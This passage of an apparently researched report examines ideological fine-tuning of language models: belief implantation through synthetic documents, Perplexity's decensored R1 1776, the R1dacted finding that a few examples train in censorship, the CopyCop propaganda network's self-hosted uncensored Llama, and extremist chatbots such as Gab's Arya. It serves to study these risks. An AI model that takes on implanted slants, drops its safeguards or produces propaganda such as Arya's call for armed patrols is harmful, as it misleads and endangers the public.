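In the voting test, each model decided whether to co-sponsor 1,000 bills, and the researchers turned its choices into an ideology score. The table shows how far each model's score was from that of the average politician of its assigned position, in standard deviations. Zero is a perfect match, and positive numbers mean the model voted too far to the right.

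| Assigned position | Phi-2, prompted | Phi-2, fine-tuned | Mistral, prompted | Mistral, fine-tuned | Llama-3, prompted | Llama-3, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive-Left | −0.2 | 1.3 | −0.7 | 1.1 | −0.9 | 1.7 |
| Left-Wing | −1.5 | 1.3 | −2.7 | 0.7 | −2.3 | −0.8 |
| Center | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 1.3 | −1.7 | 0.3 |
| Right-Wing | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.4 | −1.2 |
| Conservative-Right | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.6 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

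Fine-tuning and prompting performed about equally well in Paschalides and colleagues' results, although they write that fine-tuning consistently outperformed prompting. The fine-tuned model was closer to its target in eight of the fifteen comparisons. Each method came within one standard deviation of the target seven times, and prompting came closer for the Progressive-Left in all three models. Prompting did this well even though the models were base models, which put it at a disadvantage. The prompts named the party of each bill's sponsor, so a model could have voted largely by party label.

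A bigger problem with treating these results as evidence of commitment is that even the prompts without an ideological label told the model that it had a "strong and unwavering political ideology" and must not deviate from it. Training determined which ideology the model expressed, but the prompt may have produced much of the firmness. The answers weren't always firm, either. Asked about greater acceptance of transgender people, the Conservative-Right version of Phi-2 chose "somewhat bad for society", then added that it wouldn't call it completely bad and that the issue was complex. Yet the researchers define the Conservative-Right position as one that takes rigid stances and puts purity before compromise. They did not argue with the models, so it is not known how quickly the model would have given up the rest of its stance.

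### False facts that survive an argument

The most thorough tests of whether a trained-in belief holds concern facts, not politics. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) made Llama 3.3 70B accept false claims, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Their main method, synthetic document fine-tuning, starts with a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model uses it to write thousands of varied documents from that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers trained Llama on 40,000 of these, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages, so that it would learn the claim the way it had learned everything else from text.

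They compared this with the most convincing of 20 prompts written by Claude, and with a technique that edits individual associations inside the model. They then measured what they call belief depth, which has three parts:

- Generality is whether the model uses the claim where nobody mentions it. One task was to write code for a smart oven, and another was to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.
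- Robustness is whether the claim survives scrutiny. The researchers told the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and asked what it really believed. They also had Claude argue against the claim for four turns.
- Internal representation is whether the claim looks true from the inside. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, learns to separate true statements from false ones, and the researchers checked on which side the implanted claim fell.

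Prompting did about as well as document training on generality, but prompted models largely abandoned the belief when challenged. Models trained on documents usually kept it and often argued that Claude was wrong. Editing associations did poorly on every measure. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, up to 1,200 tokens of critical thinking made almost no difference to the belief.

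How well a belief held depended on how plausible it was:

| Type of false claim | Example | Result of document training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held, and even a stricter probe could not tell it from a true statement |
| Event within the period of the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held, and three of five such claims passed the stricter probe |
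| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held when challenged, but the stricter probe detected it |
| Flagrant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Brittle, and the stricter probe detected it |

The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text. A trained-in belief can therefore affect some tasks and not others. The researchers ran the stricter probe on a smaller Llama, and it may have picked up an oddity of the synthetic text, so failing it does not prove that a model disbelieves a claim.

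Prompting and training looked alike until someone pushed back, so political comparisons without pushback, including the one by Paschalides and colleagues, may understate what training adds. The training also used far more text than the political experiments did. Each claim had 40,000 documents, or about 20 million tokens, which cost around $80 to generate, though belief typically appeared somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Variety also mattered, since training on paraphrases of a single description worked on direct questions but did much worse on indirect ones. If ideology behaves the same way, a training set like Rozado's, with several rewordings of each answer, would produce a model that does well on political tests but less well elsewhere.

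A trained-in ideology may not behave like an implanted fact. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they implanted isolated facts, and that larger belief systems and normative beliefs could differ. A tester can check the definite consequences of a baking temperature, but "taxes are too high" is partly a judgement about what matters, and two people who accept all the same facts can disagree about it. It is unclear what a truth probe would measure for such a statement. An ideology also consists of many positions that support one another, which might make it harder to dislodge than a single fact, or easier, because a critic has more positions to challenge.

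Mainstream ideologies may also hold more easily than the false facts did, since pretraining text is full of sincere arguments for lower taxes and has almost none for an inverse cube law. Extremist ideologies often mix values with claims that contradict well-documented history, such as Holocaust denial, and those claims should hold least firmly, given the evidence about plausibility. None of these experiments tested that prediction.

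### R1 1776

Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained a far larger model, DeepSeek's R1, for public use. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had trained this open-weight reasoning model, which has 671 billion parameters, to refuse questions on subjects that China's government censors or to answer them with the official line. Perplexity released its altered version, R1 1776, on 18 February 2025, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release*. On the download page, *R1 1776*, the company promised "unbiased, accurate, and factual information".

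According to the deeplearning.ai article *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, experts listed about 300 censored topics. Perplexity gathered 40,000 prompts on them in several languages and produced a factual answer to each, with reasoning in R1's usual style. On 1,000 sensitive test prompts, the original model censored about 85% and R1 1776 censored none. General capability barely changed. The score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, fell from 80.96% to 79.8%, or about a third of one problem in a set of 30. Scores on MMLU, DROP and MATH-500, which cover general knowledge, reading and mathematics, differed by a few tenths of a point. These are Perplexity's own figures, and they are good evidence that a very large model can change its answers on hundreds of political subjects without losing its reasoning ability.

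Accuracy on the retrained subjects is more doubtful. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) assembled 10,030 prompts that R1 censored and three other models treated as harmless. R1 1776 censored none of them. The researchers then got the original R1 to answer 600 of the prompts too, and had two OpenAI models judge which answer was more accurate. One chose the original's answer 58% of the time and the other 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08. The comparison relies on AI judges, and it favoured a technique that Naseh and colleagues had developed. But a model trained to answer every question on a subject may also learn to answer when it lacks the facts.

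Some of the old behaviour came back without further training. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined a smaller version of R1 1776, with 70 billion parameters. At full precision, it discussed Chinese politics freely. When they stored each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, a routine way to save memory, it refused ten groups of topics and answered a question about Tiananmen Square with DeepSeek's stock refusal. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the full-precision version but was serving customers the compressed one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Its training had evidently suppressed the refusals without removing them, and rounding the parameters was enough to bring them back. People who run open-weight models at home often compress them, so an ideology trained into such a model could fade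 in the same way.

Chinese-language answers are a more ambiguous case. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *The model's output remains censored by CCP when using Chinese for dialogue*, the user iliang posted R1 1776's answer to whether Taiwan is a country. The answer called Taiwan an inseparable part of China since ancient times, and the model's reasoning included the goal of matching the Chinese government's position. Another user objected that nothing in the answer was obviously wrong and quoted American communiqués from the 1970s. Those communiqués acknowledge Beijing's position, but the answer went further, claiming that any denial of it violates international law.

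One example can't show how often this happens, and the cause may not be DeepSeek's censorship. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reported that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also give more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. The linguist Gautam, quoted in BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*, attributes such differences to training data, since there is much less online criticism of the Chinese government in Chinese. If so, Perplexity's training would have had to overcome what the model learned from Chinese text in general, as well as what DeepSeek added.

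### Removing a bias or installing one

Perplexity presented its work as removing a bias, while the deeplearning.ai article describes it as a way to make a model reflect its user's values instead of its developer's. Naseh and colleagues found some evidence that Perplexity had added a slant of its own. They used OpenAI's o3-mini-high as a relatively unbiased reference, and GPT-4.1 judged the original R1's answers closer to o3-mini-high's than R1 1776's were in 70% of cases. But an American model is an odd standard of neutrality on China, and R1 1776's more frequent factual errors could explain part of the difference.

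Whether retraining removes a restriction or instils a view depends largely on the question. R1 refused to explain what happened in Tiananmen Square, and a model that explains it has lost a restriction. Taiwan's status is disputed, so any set of 40,000 answers that touches on such matters will carry some view of them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects both the idea that R1's censorship was a thin mask over a neutral core and the idea that it was the model's fixed essence. On that view, Perplexity's training replaced one set of habits with another, which may well be better, rather than uncovering an unbiased R1. Perplexity tested for evasion and censorship, but those tests cannot reveal a slant in the new answers. Neither Perplexity nor Naseh and colleagues reported whether the model's views on subjects unrelated to China had changed, as research on ideological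 generalisation suggests they might.

The official line in the original R1 was quite shallow. Naseh and colleagues saw no censorship when they asked the model to summarize or translate 1,965 articles censored in China, but it did censor its answers to direct questions. This behavior is also easy to train in. The researchers added just ten of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to the reasoning training data for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which then censored 82% of new questions about Taiwan. With 30 examples it censored 95.5%, with little effect on its mathematics and science scores, and it also began censoring other sensitive Chinese topics. By the usual measures, that would count as a strong and general ideological shift from little data, but R1's summaries and translations suggest that it could still be a reflex triggered by a certain kind of question.

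### Testing commitment to an extremist ideology

A proper test would measure the ideological shift again under each kind of pressure, such as a rewording, another language or four turns of counter-argument. If, for example, the shift is 0.20 for plain questions and 0.05 after the counter-argument, a quarter of it remains. The test should also include the original model and one that is only instructed to hold the view, because every model's answers change somewhat under pressure.

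The test should include tasks that involve the trained view only indirectly. For instance, a model trained on anti-immigration answers could draft a hospital's staffing plan, and the tester would check whether foreign nurses appear in it. The tester should also argue both sides, because a model that shifts towards the user's view will look committed to its trained view when the user agrees with it. The tester should repeat everything on a compressed copy of the model, and measure factual accuracy on the trained subject as well as arithmetic.

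None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments discussed here included such a test of an extremist ideology. Paschalides and colleagues tested only mainstream American positions, and Slocum and colleagues tested only facts. Graham and colleagues got extreme answers from some of their models, but those answers don't show whether the models would have defended them.

An extremist version would be harder to interpret than a mainstream one. The original model will often refuse the questions, which leaves no starting score to subtract. If the fine-tuned model backs down in an argument, the tester can't easily tell whether its new view was weakly held or its old safety training was still affecting its answers. Repeating the test on an uncensored model would help separate the two.

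## CopyCop: a Russian propaganda network running its own models

The best-documented use of altered open-weight models in real propaganda is a Russian network of fake news websites. The American security company Recorded Future calls it CopyCop, and others call it Storm-1516. The company's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) names John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who has lived in Russia since 2016, as the very likely operator. Recorded Future's analysts say he has support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

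Dougan began with commercial tools. The AI Incident Database's *American Asylum Seeker John Mark Dougan in Russia Reportedly Spreads Disinformation* credits him with more than 160 fake news sites made with the help of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 3. The network grew much faster in 2025. Recorded Future counted 94 sites aimed at Germany's federal election that February and at least 200 others, a total it rounds to more than 300. They included 35 imitations of American local news outlets, at least 141 French sites, and an invented fact-checking organisation that published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, among other languages.

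The total overstates the number of separate outlets. Recorded Future lists about 140 addresses for French sites, but roughly a quarter are mirrors, which copy another site on the list so that its content stays online if that site is taken down.

### Who paid

Recorded Future's statement that the GRU helped pay for Dougan's model servers comes from the Washington Post and the US Treasury. Some evidence of payments emerged in November 2026, when hackers published data from Dougan's computers. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026), from the German investigative outlet CORRECTIV, reports that Yuri Khoroshevsky, an associate of Dougan's at the think tank, regularly sent him proof of payment for running the fake websites in 2022 and 2023. One receipt from August 2022 was for 108,000 roubles, then about €1,500, according to *CORRECTIV* (2026), a summary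 of the investigation by the German fact-checking site Faktenfackel.

These payments don't confirm the claim about the servers, because they came before Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024. Faktenfackel points out that the evidence for Khoroshevsky's membership of the GRU comes from the Washington Post's reporting, not from the leak. Dougan told CORRECTIV that he advises the think tank but has never taken money from anyone called Yuri. The sums were small, whoever paid them, and in 2025 Dougan complained about a budget of around $3,000 a month.

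### Evidence for self-hosted models

Some of CopyCop's articles contain a language model's messages to its operator. In February 2025, a fake American news site published a model's restatement of its task, which was to rewrite an article, along with a statement that the model could not visit websites. In June, an "exclusive" on another site, Silver City News, ended with a note that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". These leftovers are close to proof that a language model wrote or rewrote the articles, but they can't be used to identify the model, since ChatGPT and most other chatbots produce similar text.

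The February passage also gave the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends, as January 2023. Recorded Future considered this close to March 2023, the cutoff it gives for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. This is weak evidence because, as the analysts acknowledge, models often misstate their own cutoffs. The analysts also seem to have confused Llama 3.1 with Llama 3. The two altered models they suspect CopyCop of using are versions of Llama 3, and *Pravda in the pipeline*, a 2026 investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), gives December 2023 as the cutoff for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

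A script that Dougan showed on French television is strong evidence that he ran open-weight models himself. One of its functions restarts Ollama, a popular program for running downloaded models on one's own machine. Someone who only sent requests to OpenAI would have no use for that function. The script doesn't identify the model or show that its output went to CopyCop's sites.

In March 2025, a web address linked to Dougan displayed the login page of Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often install on their own servers. His related projects shared a server in Russia with known CopyCop sites, which connects the interface to the network. This is moderate evidence at best that CopyCop ran its own models, because Open WebUI can also pass requests to commercial models and outsiders could not see what was behind the login.

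Dougan's statements are the only part of Recorded Future's own evidence that points directly to the Llama family. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama, and in a French interview that June he said he ran his own models instead of using commercial services. He is in a position to know, but he also enjoys notoriety. In *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026), the Russian exile outlet The Insider reported that he had claimed to be Guccifer 2.0, the name behind the 2016 leak of Democratic Party documents, and that he sent a newspaper investigation of his GRU ties to all his friends. His statements are fairly good evidence that he hosts his own models, because the script supports them, but less reliable evidence of which model he uses.

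The supposed model size of about 8 billion parameters has the least support. The analysts looked for altered models that fitted Dougan's description and the stated cutoff, then picked the two most popular. This is a sensible guess, because an operator might well download a popular model, and one of that size runs on an ordinary graphics card. But Recorded Future describes the two models as "likely" in use in one passage and "potentially" in another.

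### The request to TASS

Dougan also told the round table that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news" and that models needed training "from the Russian perspective". He said he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for access to its articles so he could fine-tune models from Western companies. This would be ideological fine-tuning by a working propagandist, for the reason researchers had predicted.

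However, it is only evidence of an intention. Recorded Future does not report that TASS agreed or that Dougan trained anything, and his complaint suggests that he had no satisfactory model at the time. The company's later blog post, *Inside the CopyCop Playbook*, nevertheless describes the models as "fine-tuned on Russian state media sources" without offering new evidence.

The November 2026 leak includes a simulation of the program Dougan built to publish articles in bulk with AI, according to Bernhard (2026) in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“*. CORRECTIV checked samples of the data against other records, and one person confirmed having sent Dougan an email that appears in it, but the source of the data said it was incomplete. Raw Story's *'Now we have the receipts'* (2026), which relays a column by Justin Ling of the Toronto Star, reports that the program produced more than 20,000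 articles for 45 sites. Faktenfackel notes that the list of sites includes portals in Ukrainian and Swahili. This fits what Recorded Future had found from the outside a year earlier.

The program also stored Dougan's instructions to the models. He asked for pro-Russian rewrites and told the models, for example, to write as a "pro-Russian journalist". Raw Story quotes another instruction: "Write so it reads like a real person wrote it, not a machine."

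At least part of the slant therefore came from prompting. Fine-tuning may also have contributed, since a model trained on TASS articles might still have worked better with instructions. But the instructions would be less necessary if the model favored Russia by default, and Faktenfackel's summary mentions no fine-tuning. The evidence fits the simpler explanation that Dougan downloaded a model someone else had altered to stop it refusing requests, then prompted it to favor Russia.

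Llama may also have needed little fine-tuning. DFRLab gave the largest Llama 3.1 base model the opening of a 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about alleged American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Smaller models memorise less, but the 8-billion-parameter versions were presumably also trained on a good deal of Russian state media.

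### Errors in the published articles

Removing a model's refusals can also damage its ability to follow instructions, and Recorded Future thinks this hampered CopyCop. Dougan's software prompted the model to return each rewritten article in JSON, a format with labelled fields, such as headline and text, that a program can read and publish automatically. Leftover text on the sites suggests the operators struggled to get replies in this format. If a model adds a comment in the wrong place and nobody checks, the comment is published with the article.

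This evidence is useful because it comes from daily use, whereas experiments on ideological fine-tuning have mostly tested arithmetic and general knowledge. But it doesn't show that the alteration caused the errors. Nobody has given the same articles and instructions to the unaltered Llama, and small models often make formatting mistakes. The February passage may be the fault of Dougan's software, since it reads like the reply of a model that had received a link instead of an article. Ordinary chatbots also tend to add closing remarks like the one on Silver City News.

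Dougan could have prevented many of these errors by making his program reject any article that contained a phrase such as "this rewrite", but he apparently didn't, and the errors exposed the sites as machine-written. Anyone with a search engine can search for news articles that mention the writer's own knowledge cutoff, whereas the terrorism researchers who studied GPT-2 in 2019 needed a specialised detector, which missed most of their fine-tuned models' texts.

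Self-hosting gave Dougan independence from American companies. He did not accept these problems to save money. If an article has 800 tokens, 20,000 articles come to 16 million tokens, which would cost about $160 at Kimi K3.1 Pro's output price of $10 per million.

### Rewritten news and forged stories

The models mostly produced filler. The American sites published rewritten articles from international news outlets and tabloids, including pieces on entertainment and technology. By September 2025, only six of the 35 sites had carried one of CopyCop's original fabrications or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 had published only rewritten news. They were probably meant to look like established newspapers until the network needed somewhere to place a story.

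The stories that mattered relied on fabricated evidence. One accused Volodymyr Zelensky of using American aid to pay journalists for negative coverage of Donald Trump, and cited a forged document on Ukrainian presidential letterhead. Another used an interview with an anonymous man who posed as a Mexican cartel member and said Ukraine was selling the cartels American weapons. A French site published a forged WhatsApp chat about plans to arrest Marine Le Pen and other right-wing politicians. Recorded Future believes that the think tank prepared most of this kind of material, sometimes with Dougan's help. Some of it was made with AI, particularly deepfake videos, but not with the text models that rewrote the news.

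Influencers then spread the stories. An article published by EDMO, the European Digital Media Observatory, describes how this happened with a fake video about Kamala Harris. The network attributed the video to an invented San Francisco news outlet, and seemingly independent accounts on X and Telegram passed it on. People who see the clip on X may never visit the site, or may read only one page. The thousands of other articles make the story more believable only to a sceptical reader who looks around and finds what seems to be a real newspaper.

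The Silver City News article with the leftover remark was an exception to this division of labour. It was one of the fabrications, and reported supposed NATO intelligence about a massive Russian attack on Ukraine. Another Russian network, InfoDefense, passed it on, and then a site in a third network did too. So a language model at least edited one false story that spread to other networks, but a person could easily have written the story by hand.

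The models most clearly helped by saving labour. If a person needed half an hour to rewrite each article, 20,000 articles would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, and some would need someone who could write Swahili. But Dougan had already saved most of this labour with ChatGPT, so the main added benefit of an altered open-weight model was that nobody could cut off his access to it.

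### How far the stories spread

Recorded Future measured CopyCop's reach with the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020. The scale ranks an influence operation by where its content travels:

| Category | Spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | Stays within one community on one platform |
| 2 | Reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without leaving its original community |
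| 3 | Reaches several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Gets into mainstream media |
| 5 | Gets amplification from celebrities or politicians |
| 6 | Leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

Recorded Future reports that CopyCop's stories routinely reach categories 3 and 4 and have reached category 5. These are high ratings, since most covert operations get almost no attention outside their own accounts. But the scale doesn't measure how many people believe a story or change their vote because of it, so a false story that a senator repeats counts as category 5 even if every voter dismisses it.

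The ratings also provide little evidence that mass-producing text makes a campaign more effective. Recorded Future thinks that Portal Kombat, a Russian network also known as Pravda, probably publishes more than CopyCop, yet it singles out CopyCop's stories as the ones that consistently spread across platforms. CopyCop's use of forgeries and influencers probably explains the difference. Operations that use closed models can also spread widely. In *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026), CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had rated two campaigns that used ChatGPT at 4 and 5 on a six-point severity scale.

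### Chatbots as readers

Filler may be more valuable if the intended reader is another AI system. Dougan said in January 2025 that he wanted to influence what Western models learn, and a chatbot that searches the web may treat ten fake local newspapers as ten sources. His network already seemed to be influencing chatbots in June 2024, when *Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) reported that leading chatbots repeated its false stories 32% of the time in an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites.

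Chatbots have since improved. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), NPR and NewsGuard tested popular chatbots on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse. The tests used different questions, so comparing them doesn't show how much chatbots improved.

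Propaganda that gets into training data is harder to detect and to undo. DFRLab found that Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, held 37 English-language articles from the Pravda network in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Those articles are still a tiny share of the archive, and their presence does not guarantee that a model will reproduce them. The archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of them.

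### The network in 2026

The EU imposed sanctions on Dougan in December 2025, and Germany summoned the Russian ambassador over the attempted interference in its federal election. Dougan's role in that campaign is unclear. Faktenfackel notes that he denies involvement and that his publishing program lists no German sites, but CORRECTIV thinks the campaign resembles his work.

According to Lyndell, he was short of money and out of favour by 2026. In March, after Russia's communications regulator began blocking Telegram and tightened restrictions on the VPNs people use to get round such blocks, he complained to friends that the measures would "shut us off completely". The wider operation continued. Hock reports that it tried to stir up voters before state elections in Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes a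 campaign that September to undermine confidence in the Baltic states' ability to defend themselves. On 2 November, the day before the US midterm elections, YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) reported on fabricated claims against three Democratic Senate candidates.

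## Extremist movements and the models they use

Extremist movements have left far less evidence of running their own models than Dougan's network did. Researchers have mostly found people discussing such models, recommending someone else's, or announcing plans.

### FuehrerLLM

The most ambitious known plan is FuehrerLLM, a project to build a language model dedicated to Nazi ideology. Sarah Womer, an online intelligence analyst, described it in a LinkedIn post in February 2026, and Small Wars Journal's *FuehrerLLM* (2026) summarised her findings that June. The project was at an early stage and sought recruits in the United States, Germany and Argentina. It combined the model with a gaming environment and cryptocurrency features. Womer also took a screenshot of a page on X presented as run automatically by "FuehrerAI".

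The screenshot doesn't show that anyone trained a model. Anyone can claim that an account is automated, and a short instruction to an existing model could fill it with Nazi posts. Small Wars Journal relies entirely on Womer's post, and it doesn't name the underlying model or give a number of users or recruits. It describes the game and the model as a pipeline from recruitment to radicalisation, but the project is unfinished, and the evidence better supports its more modest description of a warning sign.

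Simpler Nazi chatbots already existed. Swindle reports in *Neo-Nazis Deploy AI Apps as New Creative Weapons Against Jews* that the Middle East Media Research Institute had found custom chatbots that imitated Hitler's style and promoted his genocidal ideology. Such chatbots are usually ordinary models with a hidden instruction, so these were probably instructed to play a role rather than specially trained.

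### The Base and 4chan

Rinaldo Nazzaro, the founder of the neo-Nazi group the Base, directed followers on Gab and Telegram to an existing uncensored model in case they needed information from it, according to 404 Media's *Founder of Neo-Nazi Group the Base Instructs Followers to Use 'Uncensored' AI*. He told them that it was not a chatbot and could not hold a conversation, so he apparently did not expect it to win anyone over to the group's ideology. His posts got little engagement, and 404 Media found no evidence of what his followers generated with the model, if they used it at all.

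Users of 4chan have at least discussed fine-tuning models themselves. For *Navigating Far-Right Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Koblentz-Stenzler, 2024), researchers monitored far-right forums and publications between April and July 2023. They found a 4chan user explaining how to fine-tune a model that would not object to illegal content, and others recommending GPT-4chan and similar models. Someone had also leaked Meta's first Llama model on 4chan within a week of its restricted release that February, and users then shared tutorials and altered versions. Koblentz-Stenzler writes that many technically skilled members of the far right make or fine-tune their own models, but the posts reproduced in the article contain only instructions, recommendations and ideas for possible uses. None of them shows a movement using a model that it had trained on its own ideology.

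A popular far-right theory about AI may discourage extremists from fine-tuning models. In 2016 users of 4chan's /pol/ board manipulated Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, into posting slurs and Holocaust denial. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. The episode inspired what the far right calls "Tay's Law", which holds that any sufficiently advanced AI becomes a white supremacist. Believers say developers' safeguards keep today's chatbots from doing so, which implies that removing the safeguards would be enough to produce an extremist model. But GPT-3, which had far less safety training than current chatbots, gave neutral answers about QAnon by default. An extremist who downloads an uncensored model may find it disappointingly moderate, and only then see a reason to fine-tune it.

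### Gab and its chatbot Arya

Gab, a social network popular with the far right, has a public chatbot, Arya, that expresses extremist views. Gab's founder, Andrew Torba, complained in January 2023 that every language model he worked with had a liberal, "globalist" and "satanic" outlook.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism, compared Arya with nine mainstream chatbots in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026). The researchers held conversations on antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. On each subject, the simulated user first encountered extremist ideas, then held them, and finally moved towards acting on them. The researchers rated the ten systems' roughly 1,800 responses for risk on a scale from one to five.

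Arya gave high-risk responses 162 times out of 180 (90%). The nine mainstream systems did so about once in 30 responses, or roughly 54 times in total, so Arya produced about three-quarters of the high-risk responses in the study. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes a conversation about crime by migrants in which Arya told the user to buy guns and organise a patrol of "trusted White men".

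These figures can't show whether Gab gave Arya its politics through training or through a hidden instruction, because both could produce the same answers. If Arya's weights were public, a researcher could run it without any instruction and see whether the slant remained, but Dukić and colleagues list it as a closed model. They attribute its behaviour to its design, which could mean either explanation, and recommend more transparency about chatbots' hidden instructions and training objectives, which would settle the question. Until then, Arya shows that a company can run an extremist chatbot for the public, but it isn't evidence that anyone needed ideological fine-tuning to make one.

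The test is also weak evidence of a chatbot's commitment to extremist ideas, because the simulated users introduced those ideas and a chatbot that agreed with everything would have scored badly too. But agreeableness probably doesn't explain a rate of 90%, because the three companion apps in the study, which companies market as friends or partners, were much less extreme.

### How readily unaltered models write extremist text

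Extremists have less reason to fine-tune a model if existing ones already write what they want. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested this in December 2025. For *The Safety Divide*, it gave 17 open-weight models the same 10 prompts, 10 times each. Some prompts asked for antisemitic arguments and others for dangerous information, such as how to obtain untraceable guns.

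They combined three rates into a guardrail score:

score = w₁R + w₂(1 − E) + (1 − w₁ − w₂)(1 − H),

where R is how often the model refused, E how often it used an evasive phrase such as "for educational purposes only", and H how often its response contained harmful content. The weights w₁ and w₂ depended on the prompt. Microsoft's Phi-4 did best, with 84 out of 100, and Google's Gemma-3 did worst, with 57. A model that refuses everything scores 100 whatever the weights, even if it also refuses to explain why a conspiracy theory is false. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b came close, with 99, and ADL left it out of most comparisons for that reason.

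The answers to individual prompts are more informative about propaganda. A request for Holocaust denial produced harmful content in 14% of responses, compared with 68% for the gun prompt. No open-weight model refused a prompt about an antisemitic trope of global conspiracy. However, the researchers detected harmful content mainly by searching for words such as "racist" and "kill". This method could flag an essay that calls Holocaust denial racist and miss a polite article that supports it. The researchers reviewed some responses by hand, and they call the study exploratory.

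ADL also found that GPT-5, a closed model, produced harmful content in 26% of its responses, compared with 0% for the older GPT-4o. The researchers suggest this is partly because OpenAI designed GPT-5 to give safe partial answers where GPT-4o would have refused. A fall in refusals therefore doesn't necessarily mean a model has become more useful to extremists.

In *XGUARD*, Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues (2025) concentrated on extremism and used far more prompts. They generated 3,840 by combining formats such as tweets and blog posts with different subjects, speakers and purposes, including propaganda and recruitment. They graded responses from 0 to 4, where 0 was a refusal, 2 was sympathy for extremist views, 3 was explicit propaganda and 4 was help with recruitment or attacks. The table shows how often each model produced extremist content before and after the researchers fine-tuned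 it to answer more safely.

| Model | Before | After safety fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 97% | 74% |
| DeepSeek R1 (7 billion parameters) | 83% | 68% |
| Vicuna | 75% | 77% |
| Mistral | 71% | 76% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 95% |
| Llama 3 | 3% | not reported |

Gemma's and DeepSeek's responses were mostly at levels 2 and 3, so they often amounted to propaganda or sympathy for it. The exact rates are less certain. Abishethvarman and colleagues detected extremist content with Llama 3, which was also one of the models they tested. Sorting the responses by purpose was only 28% to 51% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing among four equally common categories. The rise for Llama 2 after safety training is odd, but it fits earlier findings that fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

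In both tests, a Gemma model was among the most compliant and a Llama 3 model was among the most restrained. An extremist can try several models and keep the one that refuses least, so the worst result in each test is more relevant to misuse than the average.

In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) asked models to argue, in the style of propaganda, for the main claims of 1,000 news articles. A classifier trained on human propaganda recognised 99% of GPT-4o's articles as propaganda, 99% of Mistral Small 3's and 77% of Llama 3.1's. Three experts who read 200 of Llama's texts mostly agreed with the classifier. It was somewhat oversensitive, and also flagged 24.5% of Mistral's articles and 14.4% of Llama's when the models were asked to write neutrally. GPT-4o appealed to fear about four times as often as human propagandists did. Telling GPT-4o beforehand not to write propaganda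 did not change its 99% rate.

The claims were on ordinary subjects such as Saudi oil production and Brexit customs checks, so the results don't show that the same models would argue for a race war. GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the propaganda prompt altogether. But refusals on extreme subjects are not reliable. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reports that many leading models will try to persuade people on dangerous topics even when the prompt doesn't try to get around their safeguards. Its researchers told Google about some extreme answers from Gemini, and the company began work on a fix.

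Fine-tuning can also make a model write less propaganda. When Jose and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to prefer neutral articles to propaganda, the share of its articles that the classifier flagged fell from 77% to 10%. A company could protect its own chatbot this way, but a propagandist would download a version without that training.

### Tests of help with attacks

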